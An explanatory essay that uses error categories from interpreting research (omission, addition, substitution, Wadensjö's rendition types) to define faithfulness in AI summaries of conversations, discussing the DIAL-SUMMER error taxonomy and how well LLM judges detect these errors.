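# Defining faithfulness in AI summaries of conversations with interpreter error categories

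## What a summary of a conversation has to preserve

An AI summary of a conversation is a language model's short report of what two or more people said to each other. Such summaries now follow video meetings, customer service calls and medical appointments, and many readers never see a transcript. Mistakes can be serious. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found them making these errors. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device.

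A summary should be faithful, meaning that it agrees with the conversation it reports. Faithfulness is hard to define because a summary leaves out most of what people said. Interpreters have worked under explicit rules about fidelity for decades, and researchers in interpreting studies have been classifying the ways an interpretation can depart from the original since about 1970. Their categories are a reasonable starting point for AI summaries, although interpreting and summarizing differ in important ways.

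### An invented phone call

The following call never took place. It lasts about four minutes.

A mother phones a nurse about her son's rash. She says it began "three days ago, maybe four". She says he is allergic to penicillin, then adds, "I think, he was never tested". She says she has stopped the old cream, then corrects herself and says she has stopped it only on his face. She also says she believes the old cream caused his sister's asthma. The nurse tells her to use a new cream twice a day for no more than 10 days, and to call back if the boy has a fever. The mother asks whether he can go to school, and the nurse promises to check with the doctor.

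The call is ordinary, but nearly every part of it is hard to pass on. It includes a guess at a date, an unconfirmed allergy, a partly withdrawn statement, a medical belief that may be wrong, an instruction with an upper limit, a condition for calling back, and a promise in place of the answer the mother wanted.

### What an interpreter would do with it

Interpreters work in several modes. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, usually from a booth, to listeners wearing headphones. In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter takes notes and renders the speech "in its entirety" once the speaker has finished, according to the *Glossary* of AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters. Dialogue interpreting covers spontaneous exchanges such as police interviews and doctor's appointments, where people take turns and one interpreter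 works in both directions.

If the mother and the nurse had no common language, a dialogue interpreter would join the call and be expected to pass on everything they said. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2025), an American code that goes back to 2005, requires interpreters to render every message "without adding, omitting, or substituting", even where it seems "redundant, irrelevant, or rude". So the nurse would hear "maybe four", the theory about the asthma, and both the statement about the cream and its correction. The U.S. Courts standard for federal court interpreters has nearly the same wording, and *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.310* also prohibits "summarizing".

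*Summary Interpreting in Legal Settings* (2016), a position paper first issued in 2005 by NAJIT, the US association of court interpreters, singles out summarizing because it requires interpreters to decide which parts of the testimony are relevant. Interpreters are not qualified to decide that, and one who does so anyway becomes a participant in the case. The leading precedent is *US ex rel. Negron v. New York*, a murder case that reached a federal appeals court in 1970. The prosecution's interpreter had summarized the witnesses' testimony for the Spanish-speaking defendant in sessions of ten to twenty minutes. The court held that the summaries, however astute, could not show Negron "the precise nature of the testimony against him", and it did not need to find any mistakes in them to reach that conclusion.

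An interpreter can render everything without rendering every word. NAJIT lets an interpreter use one adjective where legal English uses two or three with the same meaning, and calls this economizing. Conference interpreters have more latitude. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the interpreting literature for people who build translation software. It gives a rule of thumb that a consecutive rendition (the interpreter's version of what the speaker said) should last about 75% as long as the original. It also says that simultaneous interpreters sometimes keep up by dropping non-crucial content, at some risk to quality. The review defines faithfulness by what the speaker meant, so a good interpreter may silently correct an obvious slip of the tongue.

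Still, a summary is much shorter than 75% of the original. A four-minute call contains perhaps 600 words, so a 40-word summary is about 7% of its length.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To get a summary, a developer gives the model the transcript and an instruction. The model then writes one piece at a time, choosing each based on the transcript, the instruction and what it has already written. The instruction can be as short as "TL;DR", which *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) mentions as a prompt for an early model. For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 for one paragraph that was faithful to the dialogue and concise, but included all necessary details.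 A prompt like that leaves the choice of necessary details to the model, a choice that NAJIT says an interpreter may not make.

A model can take details from the transcript or from what it retains from training, and the finished sentence doesn't show which source it used. Training does not necessarily teach a model to keep the two apart. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that the summarizers of their day learned to reproduce human-written summaries word by word, an objective that need not reward faithfulness. The human-written summaries in their data were the introductory sentences of BBC articles, and these sentences often contained true facts missing from the rest of the article. Today's models go through much further training, but checking each sentence against the transcript is still an extra step that may not happen.

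The interpreter's rule that nothing may be omitted, added or changed cannot be applied to summaries unchanged, because even a good summary leaves things out. The ban on omission needs to be replaced. The bans on adding and changing still make sense, though they must be less strict when one sentence has to represent six remarks.

Interpreting and summarizing also differ, less obviously, in grammar. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Contract Court Interpreters in The Federal Court* instructs interpreters to keep the speaker's first person and never to say "he says that". If an interpreter renders the mother's theory as a flat statement that the cream caused the asthma, the nurse knows whose theory it is because the mother has just spoken. A summary reports everyone in the third person, so the same flat statement doesn't show whose theory it is. A summarizer therefore often needs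 a phrase like "he says that".

### Faithful, true, complete

Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and its source conversation, which is everything the participants said, in order, true or not. Factuality is agreement between a statement and the world, whatever the source says. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, adopt this division and warn that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example where the two differ. A model reads a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might well mark this answer wrong because it contradicts the passage, while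 someone who studies factual question answering might mark it right.

Suppose the mother's theory is mistaken. A summary stating that she believes the old cream caused the sister's asthma is still faithful. A summary stating that the cream did not cause the asthma is true but unfaithful, because nobody on the call said so. A summary that simply states "The old cream caused his sister's asthma" is harder to judge, because the claim appears in the call, but only as the mother's belief. Ramnath and colleagues count this as an error they call viewpoint distortion, though they would accept it when little is at stake.

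Definitions of faithfulness that researchers wrote for news articles tend to miss the problem. In one worked example, about a company's quarterly earnings, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article is a complete and authoritative description of events. That assumption is fair for judging a summary of the article. It doesn't fit a phone call in which one speaker is guessing, takes something back and may be wrong about asthma, although the call does establish who said what.

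*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a test that adapts well to this. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that "According to *P*, *s*". The test deliberately ignores whether *P* is reliable. For conversations, *P* should be a speaker, because a hearer might hesitate over the asthma sentence if *P* is the whole call but would have no reason to if *P* is the mother.

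Completeness, as distinct from faithfulness, is the extent to which a summary covers what its reader needs from the source. *FineSurE* (2024), a framework for grading summaries, measures completeness using key facts, which are short statements that an evaluator has decided a good summary should contain. A summary is complete if it includes all of them. In the same framework, faithfulness requires only that the summarizer not manipulate the information in the source or add anything a reader could not directly infer from it.

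A summary can be fully consistent with its source and still be badly incomplete. Under the annotator guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence stays consistent even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details. "A mother phoned a nurse about a rash" would count as fully consistent, but it is useless to anyone who has to treat the boy. To judge completeness, somebody has to choose the key facts, and Ramnath and colleagues concede that what is necessary depends entirely on the user.

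### Entailment and hallucination

Much of the work on faithfulness relies on the idea of entailment. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a contest run by the US standards institute, gives the usual definition, which is that a text T entails a hypothesis H if a person reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true. This is looser than logical entailment because it allows for background knowledge and common sense. It also runs in one direction. The call entails that the boy has had his rash for less than a week, but nobody could reconstruct the call from that sentence. A conversation can therefore entail every sentence of a summary that leaves out nearly all of it. This makes entailment suitable for summaries, but it also means that checking whether the conversation entails the summary will never reveal an omission.

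The words "most likely" in the definition cause some difficulty with reported speech. A typical reader of "allergic to penicillin, I think, he was never tested" may well infer that the boy is most likely allergic. "He is allergic to penicillin" would then count as entailed, although it is more than the mother claimed. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims and that an evaluator should not merge them. An entailment test can keep them separate if H is a sentence about what the mother said, but may not if H is a sentence about the boy.

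AI researchers call content that fails such tests hallucination, and divide it into two types. In Ji and colleagues' wording, now standard, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. Their example is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source has 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In a summary of the call, it would be an intrinsic hallucination to write that the mother is still putting the old cream on her son's face. Naming the new cream as hydrocortisone would be extrinsic, because nobody on the call named it.

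An extrinsic hallucination may be true. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. One article described the contest for mayor of London without giving the year, and the journalist's summary correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues argue that additions like this are acceptable if they are factual and make the summary better, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the point. In their study, however, more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those systems are now obsolete, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. But if a model fills in "hydrocortisone", it may well have guessed right, and the doctor who reads the note still cannot tell whether the word came from the conversation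 or from a guess.

The two labels have also changed meaning. Maynez and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the source, whether or not it contradicted the source. They classed "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic because the article mentioned both Khan and the office, although it did not settle whether he had ever held it. Under Ji and colleagues' wording, that example looks extrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with a model's training data and moved additions that the input doesn't support under "intrinsic". The invented hydrocortisone is therefore extrinsic under the 2022 paper's definition and intrinsic under the 2025 one, although Ziwei Ji is an author of both papers. Comparing published hallucination rates requires checking which definition each one uses.

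### Forty words

Here is a summary of the call such as a current model might plausibly produce. It is also invented, and exactly 40 words long.

> The mother reports that her son's rash began about three days ago. He has a penicillin allergy. She stopped the old cream, which she blames for his sister's asthma. The nurse advised a new cream twice daily for 10 days and will ask the doctor about school.

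Most people would probably accept the summary on a quick reading, and parts of it are good. It attributes the asthma theory to the mother and reports the nurse's promise as a promise. "About three days" seems a fair rendering of "three days ago, maybe four", unless the doctor needs to know whether the rash came before or after something that happened on the fourth day.

The cream is harder to judge. The transcript contains some support, because the mother did say that she had stopped it, but she partly took that back one remark later. "For 10 days" keeps the nurse's number but turns a maximum into a course of treatment. The penicillin sentence drops "I think". A doctor who reads it will avoid penicillin, as a cautious doctor would have done anyway, but will have no reason to suggest a test.

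The summary also omits the fever, which doesn't make any of the remaining sentences less accurate. The omission may be tolerable if the summary is for the doctor who has to answer the question about school, because the mother has already heard the advice. But if the clinic sends the same 40 words to the mother as a record of what to do, she loses the only instruction that told her when to call back.

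## How interpreting research classifies departures from what was said

Some researchers who compare an interpreter's words with the original treat the differences as errors and count them. Others first describe how each rendition relates to the original words, and only then ask whether anything went wrong. Researchers using these two approaches can reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence. The same disagreement arises with AI summaries, which depart from the source conversation in nearly every line.

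### Omission, addition and substitution

Henri Barik was one of the first to classify interpreters' departures from what was said. *A Description of Various Types of Omissions, Additions and Errors of Translation* (1971, republished 1994) drew on an experiment in which professional interpreters, students and amateurs interpreted taped passages simultaneously between English and French. Barik wrote that an interpreter can leave out material, add material, or substitute material and so say "not quite the same thing" as the speaker.

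Barik used the word "error" only for substitutions "at considerable variance" with the original. He also recorded omissions and additions but did not call them errors. Later researchers have often counted all three as errors, which is a stronger claim than Barik's. Barik also divided each category further, for example by why an interpreter seemed to have left something out.

Counts of this kind differ less between professionals and learners than one might expect. Bozok and Kıncal (2022), in *Strategies and Errors in Simultaneous Interpreting*, asked ten final-year students and four professionals to interpret two adapted TEDx talks about Syrian refugee children. The professionals made 314 omissions from Turkish into English and 205 in the other direction, about 79 and 51 each. The students made 833 and 595, about 83 and 60 each. Four professionals are too few for a firm comparison, but their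 omissions clearly weren't all failures of skill. About two thirds were skips of a word or short phrase. The professionals also made 83 "gross phrasing changes", in which the speaker's message did not get across, and Bozok and Kıncal do regard those as errors.

The share of errors in each category also depends on the task and on what the researchers count. In *An analysis of errors in Chinese–Spanish sight translation by Chinese university students* (2025), 81% of the errors were substitutions and 17% were omissions. Sight translation means reading a written text and speaking it in another language, so the words stay in view and there is less reason to drop any. The study also counted grammatical mistakes, which made up 30% of the substitutions and can leave the meaning intact. Its substitution rate is therefore not directly comparable with one from a study that counts only errors of meaning.

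### Cokely's miscues

Dennis Cokely extended Barik's work to sign language. *Interpretation: A Sociolinguistic Model* (1992) analyzes six interpreters working from English into American Sign Language at a convention of interpreter trainers. Cokely calls a departure a "miscue". *Processing models, a workshop* (Bar-Tzur, 2001) quotes the definition as a "lack of equivalence" between the information in the original message and that in the interpretation.

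Cokely sorts miscues into five types. Omission, addition and substitution are much as in Barik. In one substitution, an interpreter signed "French culture" for "French history". In one addition, an interpreter's facial expression turned listening and speaking simultaneously into doing so carelessly. The two new types are intrusion and anomaly. In an intrusion, the interpreter carries over vocabulary or grammar from the original language. Bar-Tzur's example is the phrase "if you get my meaning", interpreted with a sign that can mean "obtain" but not "understand". An anomaly is a rendition so confused that no other type explains it. In one case, a sentence about courses taken in other departments became a string of list positions and fingerspelled letters, with no verb.

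Cokely counted many miscues, even though Bar-Tzur describes the interpreters as highly skilled. Anomalies made up 16% of the interpretations. The sentences that made sense averaged 1.21 miscues each, or 0.57 counting only miscues that would make it hard for the audience to recover the original. Bar-Tzur points out that an anomaly is the easiest miscue for a Deaf listener to notice, because the result is nonsense. A listener can't always notice a substitution or an addition, because the result can make sense, as "French culture" does.

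Many of these departures come from time pressure. In simultaneous work, the interpreter's delay behind the speaker is called lag time. Cokely's *The Effects of Lag Time on Interpreter Errors* (1986) found that interpreters with a longer lag made fewer miscues. Napier's *Linguistic Coping Strategies* reports that those with the shorter lag made more than twice as many in total. However, Metzger's *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* notes that Barik found more omissions when the lag was too long, and more errors and false starts when it was too short. A language model that summarizes a finished transcript has no speaker to keep up with, so this explanation does not apply to AI summaries, though the categories may.

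### Errors in the clinic

Medical researchers have used similar categories to ask whether interpreting errors could harm patients. The best-known study is *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters*, by Flores and colleagues (2003). They examined transcripts of 13 pediatric encounters with a Spanish interpreter, and sorted the errors into five categories:

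- **Omission:** the interpreter leaves out a word or phrase that somebody said.
- **Addition:** the interpreter includes a word or phrase that nobody said.
- **Substitution:** the interpreter replaces a word or phrase with a different one.
- **Editorialization:** the interpreter gives a personal view as if it were part of the rendition. On the invented phone call, an interpreter would be editorializing if the nurse heard that the mother "has some odd idea about asthma".
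- **False fluency:** the interpreter uses a word that is wrong or does not exist in the language. The example in KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* is calling an ear an "ear-o" instead of an "oreja".

Flores and colleagues found 396 errors, about 31 per encounter, and 52% of them were omissions. They judged that 63% of the errors, about 19 per encounter, had potential clinical consequences, whether or not any harm followed. Even among errors made by the hospital's own interpreters, about half had such potential. Some interpreters left out the dose, frequency or duration of an antibiotic. One told a mother to put amoxicillin in both of her child's ears to treat an ear infection.

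Another interpreter told a mother to apply hydrocortisone cream to her baby's entire body, when the doctor had meant only the rash on the face. A summary of the study describes this as adding an instruction. One could equally call it a substitution, with "entire body" in place of "face", or an omission of the restriction to the face. The mistake is obvious under any label, but the choice changes the percentage of errors in each category.

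A follow-up, *Errors of medical interpretation*, by Flores and colleagues (2012), compared visits with professional interpreters, ad hoc interpreters and no interpreter, using audiotapes from the two largest pediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. KFF Health News reports 1,884 errors in 57 encounters, and says 18% of the errors had potential clinical consequences. The average of 33 errors per encounter was close to the 31 in the earlier study, but the number of potentially harmful errors fell from about 19 per encounter to about six. The total number of errors is therefore a poor measure of danger, though the drop has no single obvious explanation because the settings and the people interpreting were different.

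### Would another coder find the same errors?

Error counts also depend on the coder. One coder might classify the hydrocortisone mistake as an addition and another as a substitution, and they might disagree about whether a different error could have harmed a child. The antibiotic examples are convincing without statistics, but the 52% and 63% figures depend on many such judgments.

Researchers often report agreement between coders with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

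κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the proportion of items to which both coders gave the same label. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the proportion on which they would match by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below it.

Correcting for chance matters most when errors are rare. Suppose two coders each check the same 100 utterances and mark five as errors, with no overlap. Both leave 90 utterances unmarked, so their observed agreement is 0.90, even though they agree on no errors. By chance they would both leave an utterance unmarked 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the time, and both mark it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

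Calculating kappa also requires a fixed list of items to label, which running speech doesn't have. When an interpreter skips a long sentence, one coder may record a single omission and another may record four.

Reviewers also agree more easily on some categories than on others. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study of interpreting between Azeri and Persian for 20 emergency patients, used kappa to measure agreement between two reviewers. They agreed completely about omissions and additions but only fairly well about mistranslations. This is plausible because a reviewer can find a missing phrase by comparing the two versions, but has to decide whether two different phrases mean the same thing to identify a mistranslation. AI summaries replace most of the original wording, so people who check them will constantly have to make that harder decision.

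### Renditions without a verdict

Cecilia Wadensjö, who studied interpreted police interviews and healthcare consultations in Sweden, calls what the other participants say "originals" and asks instead how each rendition relates to the original before it. In *Dialogue Interpreting and the Distribution of Responsibility*, Wadensjö describes this kind of approach as "non-normative", meaning that the researcher doesn't begin with a rule about what the interpreter ought to have said.

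Wadensjö's book *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998) distinguishes eight types of rendition. The examples in the table are invented and show how an interpreter might have handled the call between the mother and the nurse.

| Type | Relation to the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Same explicit content, in roughly the same style | "Three days ago, maybe four" reaches the nurse as exactly that |
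| Expanded | More explicit information | "A fever" becomes "a fever, a high temperature" |
| Reduced | Less explicit information | "Three days ago, maybe four" becomes "three days ago" |
| Substituted | Expanded in one respect and reduced in another | "Twice a day for no more than 10 days" becomes "morning and evening for 10 days" |
| Summarized | One rendition corresponds to two or more originals | The mother's statement about the old cream and her correction become "I've stopped it on his face" |
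| Multi-part | Two utterances by the interpreter correspond to one original, because someone else speaks in between | The interpreter gives half of the nurse's instruction, the mother says she needs a pen, and the interpreter gives the rest |
| Non-rendition | The interpreter says something that corresponds to no original | The interpreter asks the mother to speak up |
| Zero | The interpreter leaves an original untranslated | The nurse never hears the theory about asthma |

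The term "substituted rendition" is confusing for readers who know Barik's categories. A substitution in Barik's sense replaces what the speaker said with something different. A substituted rendition only has to be more explicit than the original in one place and less explicit in another, and it may still convey the meaning well.

In this scheme, the summarized rendition is the category closest to a sentence in an AI summary. It combines several original utterances, which may come from one speaker or several, and sometimes includes information from something the interpreter said earlier. The label doesn't imply that the interpreter combined them correctly. "I've stopped it on his face" and "I've stopped it", which loses the correction, are both summarized renditions. To determine which one the nurse can rely on, a researcher has to make a separate judgment by checking the originals.

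Napier remarks that Wadensjö describes many of the same things as Barik and Cokely in words with "more positive connotations", and that reduced, summarized and zero renditions could all count as omissions. But the approaches also differ in substance, because Wadensjö judges a rendition by the surrounding conversation and by what the speakers were trying to do. In an example that Metzger retells, an interviewer wanted to know why a man had left his home country. The interpreter left out the dates in the man's answer and passed on the reasons, which were apparently all that the interviewer was interested in.

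Barik would have recorded this as an omission. Metzger considers the reduction consistent with the goals of the interview, and it may well have been. But the interpreter decided that the dates were irrelevant, and the court interpreters' association NAJIT says interpreters are not qualified to make that decision. If the dates had contradicted something the man said later, the interviewer could not have noticed.

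Non-renditions raise the same problem more sharply. Metzger also retells a Deaf patient's story about a doctor who recommended surgery. The interpreter secretly signed to the patient not to make the appointment yet, and afterwards suggested getting a second opinion. The patient got one and found that the operation was unnecessary. The most useful thing the patient learned was something no speaker had said, although this is only an anecdote and few professional codes would permit what the interpreter did.

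### Ten interpreters, one consultation

Major and Napier, in *Interpreting and knowledge mediation in the healthcare setting* (2012), quote a standard of accuracy from an Australian textbook by Napier, McKee and Goswell. An interpreter must keep to the speaker's "spirit, intent and manner" and make no "additions, deletions or alterations to the meaning". If "to the meaning" applies only to "alterations", the standard prohibits every addition and deletion. If it applies to all three nouns, an interpreter may add or delete words as long as the meaning stays the same. Major and Napier's argument depends on the second, more permissive reading, and they set out to show that competent interpreters work that way.

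Major and Napier recruited ten interpreters, with one to eighteen years of experience, who worked between English and Auslan, the sign language of the Australian Deaf community. Three held Professional accreditation, which Australia regards as the ideal minimum, and the other seven held the entry-level accreditation. Each interpreted the same role-play between a real general practitioner and a deaf woman playing a patient with a broken ankle. Major and Napier analyzed one part of it, about six minutes long on average, in which the doctor asks about the patient's diet and explains that she needs tests for osteoporosis. They each classified all 412 renditions into Auslan by Wadensjö's types, then discussed the unclear cases. They did not analyze the renditions into English.

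Of the 412 renditions, 123 (30%) were close, 97 were expanded, 81 reduced, 69 substituted and 7 summarized. There were also 24 zero renditions and 11 non-renditions, but no multi-part renditions. Anyone applying the Flores definitions literally would probably find an error in most of the 289 renditions that were not close, which Major and Napier argue would misdescribe the interpreters' work. They judged that only 12 of the 81 reduced renditions lost or altered the core message, and only 5 of the 97 expanded ones added wrong information.

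The expansions are Major and Napier's best evidence. When a doctor asked whether the patient had much dairy in her diet, one interpreter asked about milk, cheese and yoghurt. Auslan has no single sign for "dairy", so the interpreter would otherwise have had to spell out the English word letter by letter. In 54 of the 97 expanded renditions, the interpreter made explicit something that the doctor had implied. Major and Napier advise caution, however, because an interpreter who expands on a technical term may have only a lay understanding of it.

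Major and Napier's examples of reduction are less clear-cut. In one, a doctor introduced the word "osteoporosis", and the patient smiled and shook her head. The doctor then asked, "Have you ever come across that word?" Instead of passing the question on, the interpreter answered for the patient, saying that she hadn't and would like to know what it meant. Major and Napier call this strategic because the patient had in effect already answered. They are probably right about what the headshake meant, but the doctor still received an answer in words on behalf of a patient who had not been asked the question.

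In another exchange, the doctor said that if the patient was short of vitamin D, "probably what we would do" is have her take a tablet, as the easiest way to raise her level. The interpreter's Auslan version was "we have to give you tablets". Major and Napier say that this conveys the core message accurately, though they concede that it might make the doctor seem bossy. That is generous to the interpreter, because changing "probably" to "have to" affects more than tone. A patient who hears "have to" may not realize that there are alternatives to discuss.

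The classification here depends heavily on what counts as "core", and Major and Napier say they decided such cases by their own intuition as experienced interpreters. They did not interview the ten participants, so they could only infer that a reduction was deliberate. For the same reason, they did not judge the 69 substituted renditions, which are a sixth of the total and the type most likely to hide a change of meaning. The low figures for harmful renditions therefore cover only part of the material. The deaf actor thought all ten interpreters had performed adequately, but she had been through the same consultation ten times and knew what the doctor was going to say.

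The study still makes it hard to defend measuring accuracy by a raw count of departures. Someone who penalizes "milk, cheese and yoghurt" as three additions, for example, has misunderstood what the interpreter was doing.

### The case for close rendering

Sandra Hale and Helen Tebble, who both study healthcare interpreting, favor staying close to the original, though not translating word for word. In *Community Interpreting* (2007), Hale recommends a "direct" approach in which the interpreter renders every turn and the doctor and patient address each other through the interpreter. Tebble, who analyzed real interpreted consultations in a 1999 article, also holds that "all turns at talk should be interpreted". Both want the interpreter to preserve the speaker's style, as do Major and Napier. Hale has found that altering a witness's style can make the witness less credible.

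Major and Napier object that Tebble's analysis of turns the interpreter leaves out does not consider why the interpreter omitted them. People may have been talking over each other, time may have been short, or the interpreter may have known that the patient understood the English. These are fair explanations for a researcher to consider afterwards, but they don't help a patient who missed something and doesn't know it was said.

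People use an interpreter because they can't follow the original, so they can't check the rendition either. Sensible cuts give the patient a clearer conversation, but the patient will usually not find out if a cut was a mistake. Close rendering makes some conversations stilted and repetitive, but it leaves less to the interpreter's judgment and lets the doctor and patient decide for themselves what is redundant.

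Dean and Pollard write in *Consumers and Service Effectiveness* that most hearing users of interpreters, and some deaf ones, assume the interpreter passes on everything with no significant deviation. Interpreters know this isn't so but rarely tell them. A strategic reduction would be easier to defend if listeners knew the interpreter was making reductions and could ask about them.

Major and Napier could separate 12 harmful reductions from 69 acceptable ones because they had video of both sides, knew both languages and could take their time. The patient in the room had none of those advantages. Wadensjö's types suit an evaluator who has the source conversation and can judge whether a reduced rendition did any harm. They do much less to protect someone who has only the rendition, such as the doctor who reads the 40-word summary of the mother's call without the transcript.

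## Matching interpreter error types to the error types used for AI summaries

AI researchers have drawn up their own lists of errors, mostly without reference to interpreting. One of the most detailed lists for conversations is DIAL-SUMMER, from February 2026. Ramnath and colleagues built it around two ways a summary changes a conversation. A summary gathers remarks from many turns (a turn is everything one speaker says before the other replies) into a few sentences, and it changes "I" and "you" to "he" and "she". Interpreters normally do neither, so the list is a good test of how well interpreter error categories apply to summaries.

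### Ten error types for conversations

Ramnath and colleagues took 200 conversations between a person and an AI assistant from a public Anthropic dataset and dropped eight of poor quality. The conversations had 4 to 20 turns. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote summaries of two to nine sentences. For each summary and error type, two full-time annotators marked whether the error occurred, in which sentences, and why. The researchers broke any ties.

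Most of their illustrations come from one conversation, in which a person asks the assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe. Five of the types concern the order of the turns and who is speaking:

- Wrong turn sequence: the summary puts turns in the wrong order.
- Missed turn: the summary doesn't mention a turn at all. A brief mention is enough, and greetings don't count.
- Speaker misattribution: the assistant "found the recipe to sound very yummy", when the person said that.
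- Speaker identity bias: the summary calls the person "she", when nothing in the conversation reveals their gender.
- Viewpoint distortion: the summary presents something a speaker said as a fact. "The assistant began looking up a recipe" is an example, because the transcript shows only that the assistant said so.

The other five concern what somebody said within a turn:

- Wrong linking: "roasted potato and beet salad", when the recipe had roasted beets and potato salad.
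- Changed meaning: tofu instead of mushroom. This type also covers exaggeration, and questions that become statements.
- Extrinsic conversation: the person asked for "a side of greens", which nobody mentioned.
- Extrinsic context: the summarizer adds its own explanation, such as that the person was probably hungry.
- Missed conversation: the summary leaves out any detail whatever, here the potato salad.

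Ramnath and colleagues count seven of the ten error types as hallucinations. The exceptions are the two kinds of missing content and viewpoint distortion, which they treat separately because its importance depends on the stakes. By that count, 70.3% of the summaries (135 of 192) had at least one hallucination, and 20.8% presented a speaker's claim as fact. Also, 29.7% missed a turn and 73.4% missed some detail.

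A summary has to leave things out, so the 73.4% should not be read as a failure rate. Ramnath and colleagues themselves call the standard "highly harsh and unrealistic". It is more surprising that about a quarter of the summaries left out nothing. The conversations were short and the prompt asked for detail, so summaries of an hour-long meeting would be much less likely to include everything.

The paper reports that 24% of summaries had at least one dialogue-level error, but missed turns, which are a dialogue-level error, affected 29.7% on their own. The 24% must therefore exclude missed turns. It probably covers only the dialogue-level hallucinations, which here are wrong turn order and misattributed speakers. Speaker identity bias also belongs to that group but never occurred (the speakers were named only "Human" and "Assistant"). The share of summaries with any dialogue-level error must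 be at least 29.7%.

The 70.3% is high, but it comes from one 2024 model responding to one prompt, and the annotators were strict. Ramnath and colleagues describe their labelling of changed meaning as "moderately harsh". They also don't report how often the two annotators agreed before ties were broken, which matters because deciding whether meaning has changed is so open to judgment.

Viewpoint distortion tended to come at the start of a summary, because people often open by explaining why they are asking and the summary repeats the explanation as fact. Unsupported comments tended to come at the end. In one of the wrong-order cases, a person asked for fun morning shows, the assistant suggested some, and the person then explained that they had meant talk shows. The summary moved the talk shows into the original request, which wrongly makes it look as if the assistant ignored the request,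 even though the person did want talk shows and the assistant did make those suggestions.

### How well other models find these errors

Ramnath and colleagues also tried four LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's output. Each judge received a definition and examples of one error, then checked each sentence of a summary for that error. For missed turns, it checked the turns of the conversation instead. The researchers ran every judgment five times and combined the answers.

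They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (faulty summaries flagged ÷ all faulty summaries + clean summaries passed ÷ all clean summaries)

Ordinary accuracy would overrate a judge that never reported errors. Viewpoint distortion occurred in 40 of the 192 summaries, so a judge that always answered "no error" would be right 79% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing, because it would correctly pass every summary without the distortion but miss all 40 that had it.

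These are the scores for whole summaries, in percent:

| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed turn | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Extrinsic context | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
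| Wrong linking | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Extrinsic conversation | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

The best score, GPT-5's 82.9% on missed turns, still leaves many mistakes. If GPT-5 were equally accurate on faulty and clean summaries, it would catch about 47 of the 57 summaries with a missed turn and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 135, so about a third of its flags would be false.

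All four judges scored slightly above or below chance on changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate more change than their annotators did. If so, the low scores partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a change. Human reviewers of interpreters' work have had similar trouble agreeing on mistranslations.

Listing the error types in the prompt helped only a little when the judges had to detect hallucination in general. Compared with a plain two-part definition, the DIAL-SUMMER list raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 65.4% to 68.4% and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 67.2%, but lowered Llama's from 64.4% to 61.0%. The error types from *FineSurE* did just as well with GPT-5. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are probably out of date. Still, on this evidence, a detailed list is useful more for helping people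 describe errors than for helping models notice them.

### Earlier lists

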